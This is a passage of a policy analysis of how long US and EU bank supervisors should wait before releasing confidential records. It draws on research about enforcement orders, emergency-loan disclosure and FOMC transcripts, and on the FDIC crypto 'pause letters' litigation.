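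The proposal would apply the same delay to records of closed banks as to those of operating banks, although a closed bank cannot suffer a run. Examiners' candour and customers' privacy would still need some protection, but they hardly justify as long a wait for a closed bank.

Other parts of the proposal would let banks share supervisory records much sooner, without asking the OCC first. Recipients could include affiliates, service providers, possible merger partners and non-profit bodies such as trade associations, mostly under confidentiality agreements. The OCC expressly excludes customers from its definition of a service provider. A bank's trade association could therefore see a letter about a customer within a year of its writing, while the customer would have to wait 25 years. The proposal would also allow anyone to publish statistics and anonymised anecdotes immediately, as long as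 they do not reveal any person's affairs.

The OCC asked the public whether to adopt the 25-year provision, whether to aggregate or anonymise the records before release, and whether a different age would strike a better balance. Anonymising 25-year-old records would make them much less useful to historians and protect very few people.

The FDIC had published a parallel proposal on 30 June. It would generally remove restrictions on disclosing confidential information more than 25 years old, according to Morrison Foerster. The OCC would need "good cause" to refuse to release old records under its provision, whereas the FDIC makes good cause a condition for releasing exempt information. FDIC staff would weigh eight factors, including the recipient's intended use, any trade secrets and the risk to financial stability.

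Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October 2026, after the FDIC extended its deadline. In 2024 the OCC proposed changes to its freedom-of-information procedures, received five comments and did not adopt a final rule, though its new proposal includes some of the same changes.

### The five-year presumption in European law

Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that ran a Ponzi scheme and entered insolvency proceedings in 2005. He asked BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, for documents from its file on the firm, including a special audit report, the auditors' reports and BaFin's internal papers and correspondence. BaFin refused. A Frankfurt court ordered it to release most of them in 2008, and a higher court agreed in 2013 that BaFin could withhold only trade secrets and similar details that it had identified one by one. BaFin appealed again,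 and Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court how far the secrecy duty in EU law on investment firms extends.

In *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a supervisor's file is not confidential as a whole. Information in it is confidential only if it is not public and its release would probably harm the firm that supplied it, a third party or the proper functioning of supervision. The supervisor must decide this when somebody asks for the information, whatever its status was when the supervisor received it. Business secrets at least five years old have normally lost their secrecy, unless the party that wants to keep them secret shows that they are still essential to its commercial position or that of a third party.

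The five-year presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy, more clearly than the OCC's proposal does. But it covers only commercial secrets. The judges said it does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy. A letter pressing a bank to drop a customer may contain few commercial secrets and much about the supervisor's strategy, so the presumption might not help the customer obtain it.

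The ruling does not guarantee access to anything else in the file either. The secrecy duty in the EU directive sets a minimum, and a member state may protect the supervisor's entire file. *Baumeister* concerned only investment firms. *Towards a Single Standard* (Smits and Badenhoop, 2019) discusses it together with *Buccioni*, a case about bank supervision.

BaFin's *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG* (2020), its staff guidance on the EU ruling in Baumeister's case, makes the unit that holds a file responsible for deciding what is confidential. The unit must normally decide document by document, and BaFin suggests recording the decisions in an index. This is thorough, but it takes staff time and leaves the decision with a unit whose own letters may be in the file. An automatic rule would save much of this work. Baumeister's case had already lasted more than ten years when the EU ruling sent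 it back to the German court for a decision.

### Publishing ratings after 90 or 180 days

The shortest delays proposed for publishing supervisory records are for ratings. In May 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council through which US bank supervisors coordinate, proposed revisions to the CAMELS rating system that it said would make it more transparent. The NCUA (2026), which regulates credit unions, quoted the council's chair, Michelle Bowman, describing a "decisive shift toward transparency, quantitative factors, and predictability". The proposed transparency mostly concerned the criteria for ratings, but some commenters wanted the ratings themselves published. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) summarised the first few dozen comment letters, which included suggestions that supervisors publish composite ratings after 90 or 180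 days. The comment period ended on 17 August.

Bruce Cahan (2020), a Stanford lecturer, had suggested in an earlier consultation a delay of two quarters, with each bank's history published back to its first rating. He argued that secrecy leaves investors guessing, and he made his own estimates from public data. His formula gave Silicon Valley Bank one of the best scores in his sample for the end of 2018. The formula gave half its weight to loans that had stopped paying interest normally and left out the S in CAMELS, which covers the interest-rate risk that helped bring the bank down.

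In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), the economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt accept that publishing ratings probably would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because the supervisors' assessments were inadequate. They still favour disclosure close to real time. They argue that examiners often put off a downgrade for several quarters because they fear being wrong, and that publication would force them to justify the delay. They think the danger that disclosure would cause runs is probably a myth, and point to two leaks that caused none. One of the leaks, as they describe it, was a count of the large banks with a middling score for operational risk and governance (11 out of 22), which is weak evidence about what would happen if a supervisor published a named bank's failing grade.

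An opinion article in The Hill argues that roughly half of the banks rated 5 eventually recover, and that publishing their ratings would leave them much less time to do so, causing more of them to fail. This is a good objection to a delay of 90 or 180 days, since a bank rated 5 may still be trying to recover six months later, but a weak objection to a delay of several years.

Delayed publication could also expose political favours to banks. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy that has called for disclosure after the fact, points out that political appointees run the banking agencies and could order examiners to improve a particular bank's rating. If ratings were published later, analysts could compare that bank's rating with those of similar banks and with its own losses.

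Ratings are less useful for finding pressure over lawful business. A composite score of 3 shows that examiners were unhappy with a bank, but a reader needs the letter or the log entry to learn whether one of its customers was part of the reason.

### Choosing the length of the delay

Existing and suggested delays range from about a month to 25 years.

| Record | Delay | What starts the clock | How it becomes public |
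|---|---|---|---|
| SEC comment letters | At least 20 business days | The end of the review | Automatically |
| Composite CAMELS ratings (commenters' suggestions) | 90 or 180 days | The rating | Automatically |
| Discount-window loans | About two years | The loan | Automatically, with the borrower's name |
| FOMC transcripts | About five years | The end of the year in which the committee met | Automatically |
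| Business secrets in EU supervisors' files on investment firms | Five years, as a presumption | The age of the information | On request, if national law gives access |
| OCC records (proposed) | 25 years | The record's creation or receipt | On request, unless there is good cause to refuse |

Some of the more sensitive records have shorter delays. News that a bank has had to borrow from the central bank can alarm depositors, yet Congress set a delay of only two years for it. Many supervisory letters would alarm depositors less, but the OCC proposes to keep them confidential for 25 years.

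A better method compares how quickly the harm from publication fades with how quickly its value as a check on officials fades. Suppose that both halve at a steady rate. Let H be the harm from publishing on the first day and h the number of years in which it halves. Let A be the accountability value of publishing on the first day and a the number of years in which that halves. Publishing after t years then has a net value of

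A × 2^(−t/a) − H × 2^(−t/h)

If harm fades faster than accountability, the net value is greatest when

t = log₂[(H × a) ÷ (A × h)] ÷ (1/h − 1/a)

A negative answer means that the agency should publish at once.

As an invented example, suppose that on the first day, the harm from publishing a letter about a lawful customer is twice the accountability value. The harm halves every six months as the bank sorts out its affairs, while the accountability value halves every three years. Publication starts to do more good than harm after about seven months. The best delay is a little over two years, because until then the harm falls faster than the accountability value. If the initial harm were ten times the accountability value, the best delay would rise only to about three and a half years.

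How fast the harm fades makes more difference. If the harm from the same letter halved only every 2.6 years, the best delay would be about 24 years, close to the OCC's figure, but by then the accountability value would be below 1% of its original level. The model gives a delay that long only when there is almost nothing left to gain from publishing. Such a delay may suit a few kinds of record, such as a description of how criminals could get around a bank's controls if the bank is slow to replace them, but it seems unlikely to suit most letters.

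In practice, accountability drops at particular dates as the delay grows, rather than declining steadily. The heads of the FDIC and the OCC serve five-year terms and often leave when the presidency changes hands. Tort claims against the US government generally must reach the agency within two years, and most other civil claims against it expire after six, although courts sometimes start the period later for people who could not have known of the injury. Publishing a month before one of these dates can be far more useful than publishing a month after it. An agency choosing a delay should list the dates and aim to publish before the most important ones.

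The harm from publishing a record also depends on what it contains. A bank's shortage of cash may last a few months, while a customer's personal details may stay sensitive for life. Secrets about AI models vary too. A developer's training method may be out of date within a year, but a way around a model's safeguards stays dangerous while people still use the model. One delay for a whole document will be too long for some of its parts and too short for others. The agency could publish an official's request and the reason for it early, and hold back the bank's financial details until later.

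A fixed delay can also expire at a bad moment. Under a 180-day rule, a letter that the FDIC sent on 14 September 2022 would have become public on 13 March 2023, the Monday after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Agencies would need some power to postpone publication. To prevent abuse, somebody outside the office that wrote the record should sign each postponement and give the inspector general the reason, and the postponement should lapse after a few months unless renewed. The agency could publish the number of postponements immediately without endangering any bank. The rule would also have to require the agency to keep each record until its release date, or officials could avoid publishing a record by destroying it.

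### A letter dated 11 March 2022

The FDIC sent one of its pause letters on 11 March 2022, a month after Martin Gruenberg returned to lead the agency as acting chairman.

With a delay of 180 days, the letter would have come out on 7 September 2022. The FDIC was still sending such letters, so Congress, the crypto industry or other banks could have challenged the policy while it was in use. Publication would also have been riskiest then, because the crypto exchange FTX collapsed two months later and depositors grew nervous about banks with crypto customers. Leaving out the bank's name would have removed most of that risk.

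A two-year delay would have ended on 11 March 2024. The bank failures of spring 2023 were a year in the past, Gruenberg was still chairman, and a presidential election was eight months away. The Fed was publishing more sensitive information after the same two-year delay. The Federal Reserve's *Discount Window Announcements* include a note of 29 March 2024 about five loans to one borrower in the first quarter of 2022, when the FDIC wrote its letter. By that date anyone could look up which banks had borrowed from the Fed that winter, while the FDIC's request to the bank was still secret.

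With a five-year delay, the letter would become public on 11 March 2027, more than two years after Gruenberg and the president who had appointed him left office in January 2025. Someone with a civil claim subject to the six-year limit would have a year left to bring it. With a 25-year delay, the letter would stay closed until March 2047, when an official who was 45 when it was written would be 70.

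A freedom-of-information lawsuit led the FDIC to release the pause letters in December 2024, heavily redacted, and again in January 2025 with fewer redactions. The letter of 11 March 2022 was nearly two years and nine months old at the first release. A two-year rule would have released it about nine months sooner, before the election instead of a month after it, and without the expense of a lawsuit. Neither the five-year nor the 25-year rule would have released it by now.

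A long delay could even have made matters worse. If the letter had been due for release in 2047, the FDIC would have had an extra argument in court for withholding it in 2024. A lag rule should therefore set the latest date for release and state that requesters keep any right they have to see the record earlier. For letters like this one, a supervisor could publish the request and its stated reason, without the bank's name, after 180 days and the full text after two years, the same delay the Fed uses for the names of its borrowers.

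## What publication has done to supervisors and firms: the evidence

Publishing a supervisor's letters after 180 days or two years is worthwhile only if it makes supervisors more careful without doing much harm to banks or silencing examiners. Economists have tested each of these effects, mostly on records that are easier to study than letters. They have studied formal orders against banks, the names of banks that took emergency loans, and transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings.

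### Enforcement orders after 1989

US regulators could issue formal enforcement orders from 1966 but generally kept them secret until August 1989. In 1985 the FDIC proposed publishing them. Banks warned of runs, only 57 of 768 comment letters supported the idea, and the proposal stalled. Congress required publication in 1989, in a law responding to the collapse of many savings and loan institutions.

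Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, compared orders from before and after the law. Their freedom-of-information requests to the FDIC and the National Archives for the earlier, secret orders failed. But the law also made regulators announce the end of each order, so they could identify a secret order from 1987 through a public notice from 1990. Their sample runs from 1985 to 1997 and covers 1,105 banks that received an order and 920 that did not, which were of similar size and in the same counties.

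Once orders were public, regulators were about five times as likely to issue one. They also relied more on figures that outsiders could see. A bank with many bad loans (75th percentile) was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few (25th percentile) before the change, and 1.81 times as likely afterwards. Capital and profits had made little difference before 1989, but afterwards banks weak on either were clearly more likely to receive an order. Regulators also stepped in after smaller falls in capital.

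The fivefold increase is probably too high. If a bank received an order in January 1986 and cleared it in three years, the order ended seven months too early to appear in the public record. The method therefore undercounts secret orders, especially those that banks cleared quickly. For a later version, Kleymenova and Tomy collected some original orders from 1983 and 1984 at the National Archives. In that version, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, the figure for bad loans rose from 1.48 to 1.75, about half the increase in the earlier draft.

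The 1989 law also raised fines, and Congress was angry with regulators about the savings and loan crisis, so regulators had other reasons to get tougher. In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) tested whether the crisis or competition from savings institutions could explain their results, and the results held up. Their most persuasive test uses local newspapers. In counties with more newspapers per head, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders after the change and intervened 31% faster. The journal version (2022) also reports sooner and more frequent intervention in these counties. A national crisis or a higher maximum fine would not obviously produce that pattern, though counties with many newspapers may differ in ways the researchers could not measure.

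Publicity seems to have made regulators quicker, tougher and more inclined to act on evidence that others could check. The reliance on checkable evidence would help a bank under pressure over a lawful customer. The Chicago field supervisor, for example, would have had trouble publicly defending the use of a Better Business Bureau grade as evidence. The toughness might not help, because a regulator who fears headlines about a failed bank has a reason to intervene more, and might equally fear headlines about a bank that served payday lenders. Formal orders need legal grounds, so a study of orders cannot show how publicity affects requests made without them.

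The orders also became 46% longer, contained more boilerplate, and required another five and a half years of education to understand. Officials may likewise use stock phrases when they write reasons for a contact log that the public will later see.

Regulators can avoid publicity by issuing fewer orders. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* found that formal enforcement has fallen in steps under administrations of both parties. The three main agencies averaged 341 actions a year in 2017–2019 and 263 in 2023–2025, according to Banking Dive's report of the Brookings figures. The Fed's average fell from 81 to 42 and the FDIC's from 168 to 126, while the OCC's rose from 91 to 95. Publication was the rule throughout, so it did not prevent the decline. The counts do not show whether supervisors became more lenient or settled more matters in private memoranda. Kleymenova and Tomy studied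 only the most severe kinds of formal order, so their data would not show this either.

### Deposits and failures

The banks that objected in 1985 were partly right about depositors. Kleymenova and Tomy followed each bank for three years before and three years after its order. Deposits fell by 3.2% to 7% more at banks with public orders than at banks with secret ones, depending on how the researchers matched the two groups. Banks that received more press coverage lost more deposits. These losses are serious but far from a run. Silicon Valley Bank, by comparison, lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day.

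The 2019 draft also reports that, after 1989, uninsured deposits fell by 24.9% at banks with an order, compared with similar banks without one. Insured deposits, whose owners had little to fear, fell by 15%. This comparison mixes the effect of publicity with everything else that happens to a bank under an order, which may well include shrinking on the regulator's instructions. The range of 3.2% to 7% is a better guide to the effect of publicity than the much larger 24.9%, because both groups of banks in that comparison had orders.

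Banks with public orders also failed more often. According to Chicago Booth, the increase was 36% to 45% relative to the period of secrecy, and these banks failed nearly nine months earlier. Withdrawals may have caused the failure of banks that might have recovered, which would support the objection to publishing failing grades after only 90 or 180 days. Regulators may also have become better at choosing which banks needed an order. In the 2019 draft, an order strongly predicted failure after 1989, whereas under secrecy failing banks had been less likely to receive one. An early failure is not always a bad result, since an insolvent bank that stays open can run up larger losses for the insurance fund.

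All these figures come from the prompt publication of an official verdict on a weak bank. Publishing a two-year-old letter about a lawful customer would probably do about this much harm at worst.

### Banks that took emergency loans

In February 1932 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal rescue agency, began lending confidentially to struggling banks. That summer the House of Representatives required the RFC to report its borrowers, and on 22 August the *New York Times* printed the first list. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, counted the applications from banks in five states. Banks that had never applied before sent in 3.45 applications a day before publication and 0.60 a day from then until federal deposit insurance began in 1934. Total requests, including renewals, fell only from 4.71 to 4.03 a day, because existing borrowers kept applying.

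Some of the drop was bound to happen, since each bank has only one first application to make and the neediest banks probably applied early. But in Vossmeyer's statistical model, which allows for the previous day's applications, the sharpest break comes when the newspaper published its first list.

*Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017) reports that depositors also withdrew more from banks on the lists than from banks left off them, although this effect faded for the first banks named once later lists came out. Vossmeyer cites an earlier estimate that the named banks' deposits fell by 5% to 7% relative to their assets. Historians of the RFC do not all agree, and she also cites a study that found positive effects from publication.

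Some banks could instead borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which was still confidential. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, studied banks in the Fed's Sixth District, in the South-East. After the lists appeared, some RFC borrowers moved to the discount window. Those that stayed with the RFC reduced their safe assets by 9 percentage points of total assets, while those that moved kept theirs steady. Banks that had already been named were 52% more likely to borrow from the RFC again. If a rule covered officials' letters but not their calls, officials might switch to calls, as some of these banks switched to the discount window.

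Modern evidence suggests that banks fear exposure more than the reactions of their investors or supervisors justify. The Fed kept the names of discount-window borrowers secret during the financial crisis of 2007–2009, then released them in March 2011 after losing a lawsuit brought by news organisations. In a preliminary draft, *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, Kleymenova (2013) found that investors reacted well to the release. The borrowers' shares gained 1.1% over four days relative to similar banks, and the yield on the bonds they issued was 1.16 percentage points lower. But over the next two quarters trading in their shares became more expensive, and the banks built up cash and cut risky assets. Kleymenova thinks they were trying to avoid having to borrow from the Fed again.

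Beyhaghi and Gerlach (2023), in *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending*, examined 42,726 discount-window loans from 2003 to 2019. They found no general fall in a bank's share price after it borrowed. To test whether supervisors punished borrowers, they compared federal and state examiners, who take turns at many state-chartered banks on a schedule unrelated to the bank's health. Only the Fed's examiners had access to the discount-window records, yet they were no more likely than others to downgrade a bank that had borrowed. Borrowers later defaulted about three times as often as other banks, so borrowing was a sign of trouble that outsiders apparently did not see.

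Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that the fear persists because secrecy prevents a bank from checking how other borrowers fared. This explanation has become weaker since the two-year disclosure rule took effect, because a bank can now check what happened to past borrowers' share prices, though it still cannot see how examiners treated those borrowers.

Banks still pay more to avoid the Fed's discount window. In *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, a New York Fed paper revised in March 2026, Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024) used records of individual overnight loans from April 2014 to July 2024 to look for banks that borrowed in the market at a higher rate than the Fed was charging. They found almost none before 2020, apart from two days of market trouble in September 2019. Between July 2022 and July 2024, more than half of the banks that borrowed in this market paid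 more than the Fed's rate at least once. Over the whole period, banks that paid the higher rates would have saved 10.1% of their interest on those loans by borrowing from the Fed.

Two-year publication may be one reason, and Armantier and colleagues list it as a possibility, but their data begin after the rule took effect, so they can't compare it with an earlier period. Banks were already avoiding the window before the rule existed. *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (2015) found that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the window, and 1.26 points more after Lehman Brothers failed. The relative cost then was 7.5% of interest, lower than in the later decade, but the two periods differ in too many ways to attribute the increase to publication. Hal Scott, of the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a policy group, disputes the newer evidence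 of stigma because overnight lending between banks is now so small.

Faster disclosure may worry the largest banks more. The Fed publishes weekly balance-sheet totals by region. Kelly, a researcher at Yale, argues that these can still reveal when one big bank has borrowed, despite changes the Fed made in 2020. Beyhaghi and Gerlach found no unusual share-price movements around the weekly releases, even for the largest banks in a region. However, their data end in 2019, before the bank failures of 2023 showed how quickly depositors can now leave. A supervisor that publishes quarterly counts of its requests to banks should not break them down so finely that they could identify a single bank.

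Firms can change their behaviour because they expect harm from publication, even if the harm never comes. A bank that expected its supervisor to publish every letter about unpopular customers might turn those customers away to avoid receiving one. The publication rule would then add to the pressure it was supposed to expose. Leaving the bank's name out of the published letters would remove most of that incentive.

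### What Fed officials stopped saying

The Fed's interest-rate committee, the FOMC, provides the best evidence on self-censorship, because its members suddenly went from speaking in private to speaking on the record. Until October 1993, most of them believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings. They then learned that staff had kept typed transcripts, and the Fed soon agreed to publish past transcripts with a five-year delay. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

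In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the transcripts of 149 meetings from 1987 to 2006, using software that counts words and sorts them by topic. They concentrated on 19 members who served when the rule changed. Because the economy was also changing, they compared newcomers with veterans too. Newcomers are still building their reputations, so they should care more about what future readers will think.

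The table gives the changes in the part of the meeting where members debate what to do about interest rates, as percentages of the average before November 1993.

| Measure | Average change | Newcomer's change relative to a veteran with 20 more years at the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +30% | +17% (not statistically significant) |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −29% | −52% |
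| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |

Members delivered longer, more scripted speeches and questioned each other less. Newcomers also became less likely than veterans to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposal, although the difference was small.

The effects looked better in the earlier part of the meeting, when members presented prepared views of the economy. Newcomers cited more data and raised a wider range of topics, and their colleagues, Greenspan in particular, became more likely to take up those topics. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That conclusion depends on a measure of who influenced the topics of discussion, which does not show that the committee made better decisions. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), which describes a study of whether members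 gave reasons for their views before and after the same change, is also reassuring.

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in 2026, thinks recording meetings still inhibits debate. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) describes his idea of limiting transcripts to encourage freer discussion, while still releasing those from the second day of each meeting, when members vote. In June he said the Fed would review its communications, including transcripts, before the end of the year, according to State Street's *What happens with a less transparent Fed*. If the first day is mostly about the state of the economy, Hansen and colleagues' findings count against his idea, because it would hide the discussion that publication seems to have improved and publish the one in which members became more timid.

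Officials may also have moved their disagreements out of the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that members negotiate potentially embarrassing differences beforehand, citing dissenting votes. The Fed's Washington governors dissented about five and a half times a year from 1957 to 1993, and only four times in total from 1994 to 2013. But the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks were recorded at the same meetings, and their dissents fell only from about 4.6 a year to 3.6.

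Private access to the chairman could explain part of the gap. Greenspan visited each governor in the week before each meeting to explain which way he was leaning, while most of the presidents worked in other cities. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such one-to-one talks, but they doubt that the talks explain their findings, because the results are stronger for the presidents alone.

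Votes are a rough measure of candour. EconReporter's *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* (2026) counts four dissents, one by a governor, at Jerome Powell's last meeting as chairman, after a run of unanimous votes from July 2022 to September 2024. The transcript rule did not change during this time. EconReporter also argues that officials sometimes disagreed more during the unanimous period than at Powell's last meeting.

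A bank examiner can go off the record more easily than a Fed governor. The examiner can simply telephone a bank, whereas the FOMC has to meet to vote and broadly follows the spirit of a 1976 open-government law that discourages the whole committee from settling matters beforehand. Publishing supervisory letters could therefore move more of the conversation out of sight than publishing FOMC transcripts did. The transcripts also don't show how much bankers would hold back from examiners, because FOMC members were mostly talking to each other and their own staff. An inspector general who already interviewed a sample of banks each year to check a contact log could also measure how much bankers hold back, if the interviews began before the first letters were published.

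## Freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits: the crypto pause letters

A freedom-of-information request can make a supervisor's letter public long before any publication delay expires, but the requester has to know that the letter exists. An inspector general disclosed the existence of the FDIC's pause letters. A crypto company then had to make a request, appeal, sue and wait for a judge before the public could read them. The dispute ended in February 2026, 28 months after the first public account of the letters.

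### A report with the numbers missing

That first account was FDIC OIG's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023), published on 17 October. Its evaluators disclosed that the FDIC had sent the letters between March 2022 and May 2023. The FDIC's senior managers had asked for redactions, most of which were marked Exemption 8. The redactions hid how many banks had received a letter, how many had ever received an answer, and several lines about the agency's instructions to its regional offices.

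Publishing the total number of banks that received letters would probably not have harmed any of them. The evaluators did publish a similar number: by January 2023 the FDIC knew of 96 banks under its supervision that were engaged in crypto-related activity or had expressed interest in it. In February 2025 the FDIC (2025) published the missing total of 24. If nearly all the recipients were among the 96, about a quarter of the interested banks had received a letter. That share tells the public about the FDIC's policy without revealing anything about a particular bank.

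Despite the gaps, a requester now had a name for the documents, a range of dates and official confirmation that they existed. Without that confirmation, an agency can sometimes refuse to say whether it holds the records. The FDIC did so four times in the 2025 fiscal year, twice citing Exemption 8 among its reasons, according to its *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026). It could hardly do the same for letters that its own inspector general had described.

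### The refusal and the lawsuit

In November 2023 Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange, asked for the letters through History Associates, a research firm that specialises in freedom-of-information requests. The FDIC refused the whole request, saying the letters were confidential supervisory information, and then rejected an appeal. Grewal (2025), in *Testimony of Paul Grewal*, told a House subcommittee that the agency had apparently not searched for the letters or considered releasing redacted copies. Grewal is Coinbase's chief legal officer and not a neutral witness, but the judge later had to order the FDIC to go through the letters and decide what to redact, which fits his account.

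The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In a letter asking a bank to delay a Bitcoin service, the sensitive part may be little more than the names of the bank and its business partners. The breadth of Exemption 8 still makes it tempting to withhold by category, treating a whole type of record as exempt without examining each document.

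History Associates sued the FDIC on 27 June 2024. In September the judge, Ana Reyes, ordered the agency to produce a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. In November she ordered it to redact the 23 letters it had identified and hand them over by the 22nd. Coinbase has posted the docket, including her orders. Orrick's *Lawsuit reveals crypto “Pause Letters” issued by FDIC* (2024) reports that the letters became public on 6 December, when the parties filed them in court.

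The public versions of the letters were heavily redacted. Judge Reyes asked for four of them without redactions and compared the two sets. On 12 December 2024 she wrote that the FDIC seemed to have made no good-faith effort in its redactions and could not "blanket redact everything that is not an article or preposition." She ordered new versions by 3 January and told the agency to be ready to defend each redaction to her in private. The new versions were filed publicly on 17 January 2025, along with two letters that had not been in the first batch.

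The judge's private reading mattered because the requester could not tell which redactions were justified. A judge with less time or patience might have accepted the first redacted version.

### What the FDIC asked banks to do

One of the FDIC's letters is readable almost in full. The regional director in San Francisco sent it on 21 October 2022 to the board of a bank that wanted to let customers buy, hold and sell Bitcoin through a mobile app. The bank's managers had first presented the project to FDIC staff on 6 May 2021. They gave an update in April 2022, supplied documents in April and June, and reported in August that the project had moved into testing. The FDIC sent a new list of questions on 6 October. In the letter, the regional director asked the bank to "refrain from providing this service to its customers" until the agency had finished its review.

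She set no date for finishing it. The letter contains no finding that the bank had broken a law or managed the project badly. It includes a warning that the letter was confidential and the bank could not make it public.

Grewal quoted from several other letters:

| Date | What the bank planned or had done | What the FDIC asked |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2022 | Offer customers Bitcoin and Ethereum through its app | Pause all crypto-related activity |
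| 9 September 2022 | Store crypto for customers, help them trade it and let them spend Bitcoin | Not proceed until the FDIC had finished its review |
| 17 October 2022 | Had bought three crypto-assets and swapped less than $25,000 of them for a non-fungible token (a unique digital item) | Buy no more until the FDIC had finished its review |
| 5 May 2023 | Open an account for the reserves behind another firm's stablecoin, a crypto-asset designed to hold a steady value | Not proceed with any crypto-asset activity until an unspecified time |

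Most of these letters were about products a bank wanted to offer or assets it wanted to own. Only the last concerned an ordinary deposit account for a crypto business. In the Chicago case, by contrast, officials pressed a bank to stop serving an existing customer. Coinbase's complaint accused regulators of trying to cut crypto firms off from the banking system, but these letters don't show that. Still, a bank that shelved its Bitcoin service also took business away from the company that would have run it.

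### A campaign or a precaution

Grewal called the letters part of a secretive and indiscriminate campaign. He pointed out that the FDIC sent them regardless of the size of the activity and set no time limit on the pauses. In January 2023, while letters were still going out, the FDIC and the other agencies said publicly that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of lawful customer. Grewal also found it sinister that letters went to boards of directors, but that point is weak because supervisors routinely address serious matters to a bank's board.

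Travis Hill, who became the FDIC's acting chairman in January 2025, reached a similar conclusion after reading more of the correspondence. He said in the FDIC (2025) announcement that almost all of the banks' requests had met resistance, with some banks receiving repeated demands for information and others hearing nothing for months, and that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying." Hill could see the unredacted files, but he had publicly criticised the agency's crypto policy the previous year.

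The FDIC said at the time that it was taking a deliberate and cautious approach so that it could assess the risks to banks, consumers and financial stability before giving each bank an answer. There were good reasons for caution. The total value of crypto-assets fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. In 2022 a crypto company went bankrupt after telling customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money. The agencies had promised in 2021 to clarify which crypto activities banks could legally carry on, but the question was still unsettled.

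The inspector general's findings make it harder to accept that the pauses were for study. By October 2023, 19 months after the first letter, the FDIC had not completed a risk assessment of any crypto activity. It had not set a timetable for replying to the banks or defined what would end a review. Some banks had received no feedback by August 2023, though the evaluators noted that the FDIC had kept in touch with them.

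bankregblog, a blogger with declared doubts about crypto, took a middle position in *FDIC IG Report Provides New Details on FDIC's Approach to Crypto*, published the day the inspector general reported. The blogger found it easy to believe that some banks were doing silly things that they should have stopped, but questioned whether "ghosting" them was the best way to make the point. The blogger also noted that some letters seemed to predate the FDIC's general notice of 7 April 2022, which asked banks to report their crypto plans.

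The letters show that the FDIC could hold up a bank's project indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. For a bank waiting for an answer, it made little practical difference whether hostility or slow work caused the delay. The letters cannot establish what the officials intended, because they are finished documents addressed to banks. Evidence of motive would more likely be in internal emails like those from Chicago.

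### The release of 5 February 2025

The court had obtained readable copies of the letters before the FDIC's leadership changed. On 22 January 2025, two days after the new president took office, Reyes ordered the agency to produce any other pause letters by 7 February. According to Grewal, she agreed that the FDIC had read the original request too narrowly.

Two days before that deadline, the FDIC published a 790-page file of 175 documents. Sixty-four were further correspondence with the 24 banks, and the other 111 concerned the crypto activities of other institutions. Hill said the release went beyond what the law required. It included cases that a request for "pause letters" was likely to miss, because a bank that had only waited months for a reply had no such letter.

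The release was also political. Hill was exposing the conduct of an agency that Gruenberg had led, and he put his own interpretation at the top of the announcement. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC releases documents on crypto supervision of banks* (2025) reported that the release came before a Senate Banking Committee hearing on "debanking". It also came a day before Grewal testified in the House. The FDIC had asked Reyes to unseal the transcript of her January hearing before the senators met. She unsealed it on 3 February but warned that her comments had been preliminary and did not indicate how she would rule. The FDIC reversed its crypto policy in the spring, and Latham & Watkins' *FDIC Removes Roadblocks to Crypto Activities in the Banking Sector* (2025) reported that the agency also planned to help replace two joint statements on crypto risks from early 2023.

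The documents are still genuine. New leaders can easily expose their predecessors because they control the files and lose little by releasing them. Without a change in leadership, the agency would probably have released only what the judge ordered. But new leaders also choose what to release, and outsiders cannot compare it with what remains confidential. Former officials who want to answer the accusations may need records that are still confidential.

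The FDIC's later conduct was mixed. It reissued some of the documents in March 2025 with fewer redactions, and it regularly publishes its chairman's schedule and a log of requests. In its report for the year to March 2026, the most prominent records it listed as released voluntarily were the crypto correspondence and papers on the board's response to the bank failures of March 2023, both about decisions made under Gruenberg. In July 2025, with Hill in charge, the agency asked Reyes to rule in its favour over the letters and to dismiss a second claim, about how it handles requests.

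The redactions removed the banks' names but left the regional directors' signatures. That may give an official who expects the next administration to publish her letters another reason to telephone banks instead of writing, though a fixed publication date would at least apply equally to letters written under either party's administration.

### The settlement

The second claim widened the case from 25 letters to how the FDIC generally handles freedom-of-information requests. In May 2025 Reyes ordered the agency to search for its policies on answering requests and to hand over three years of written training materials. She heard arguments on 19 November, reserved her decision and told both sides to report back on 5 January 2026.

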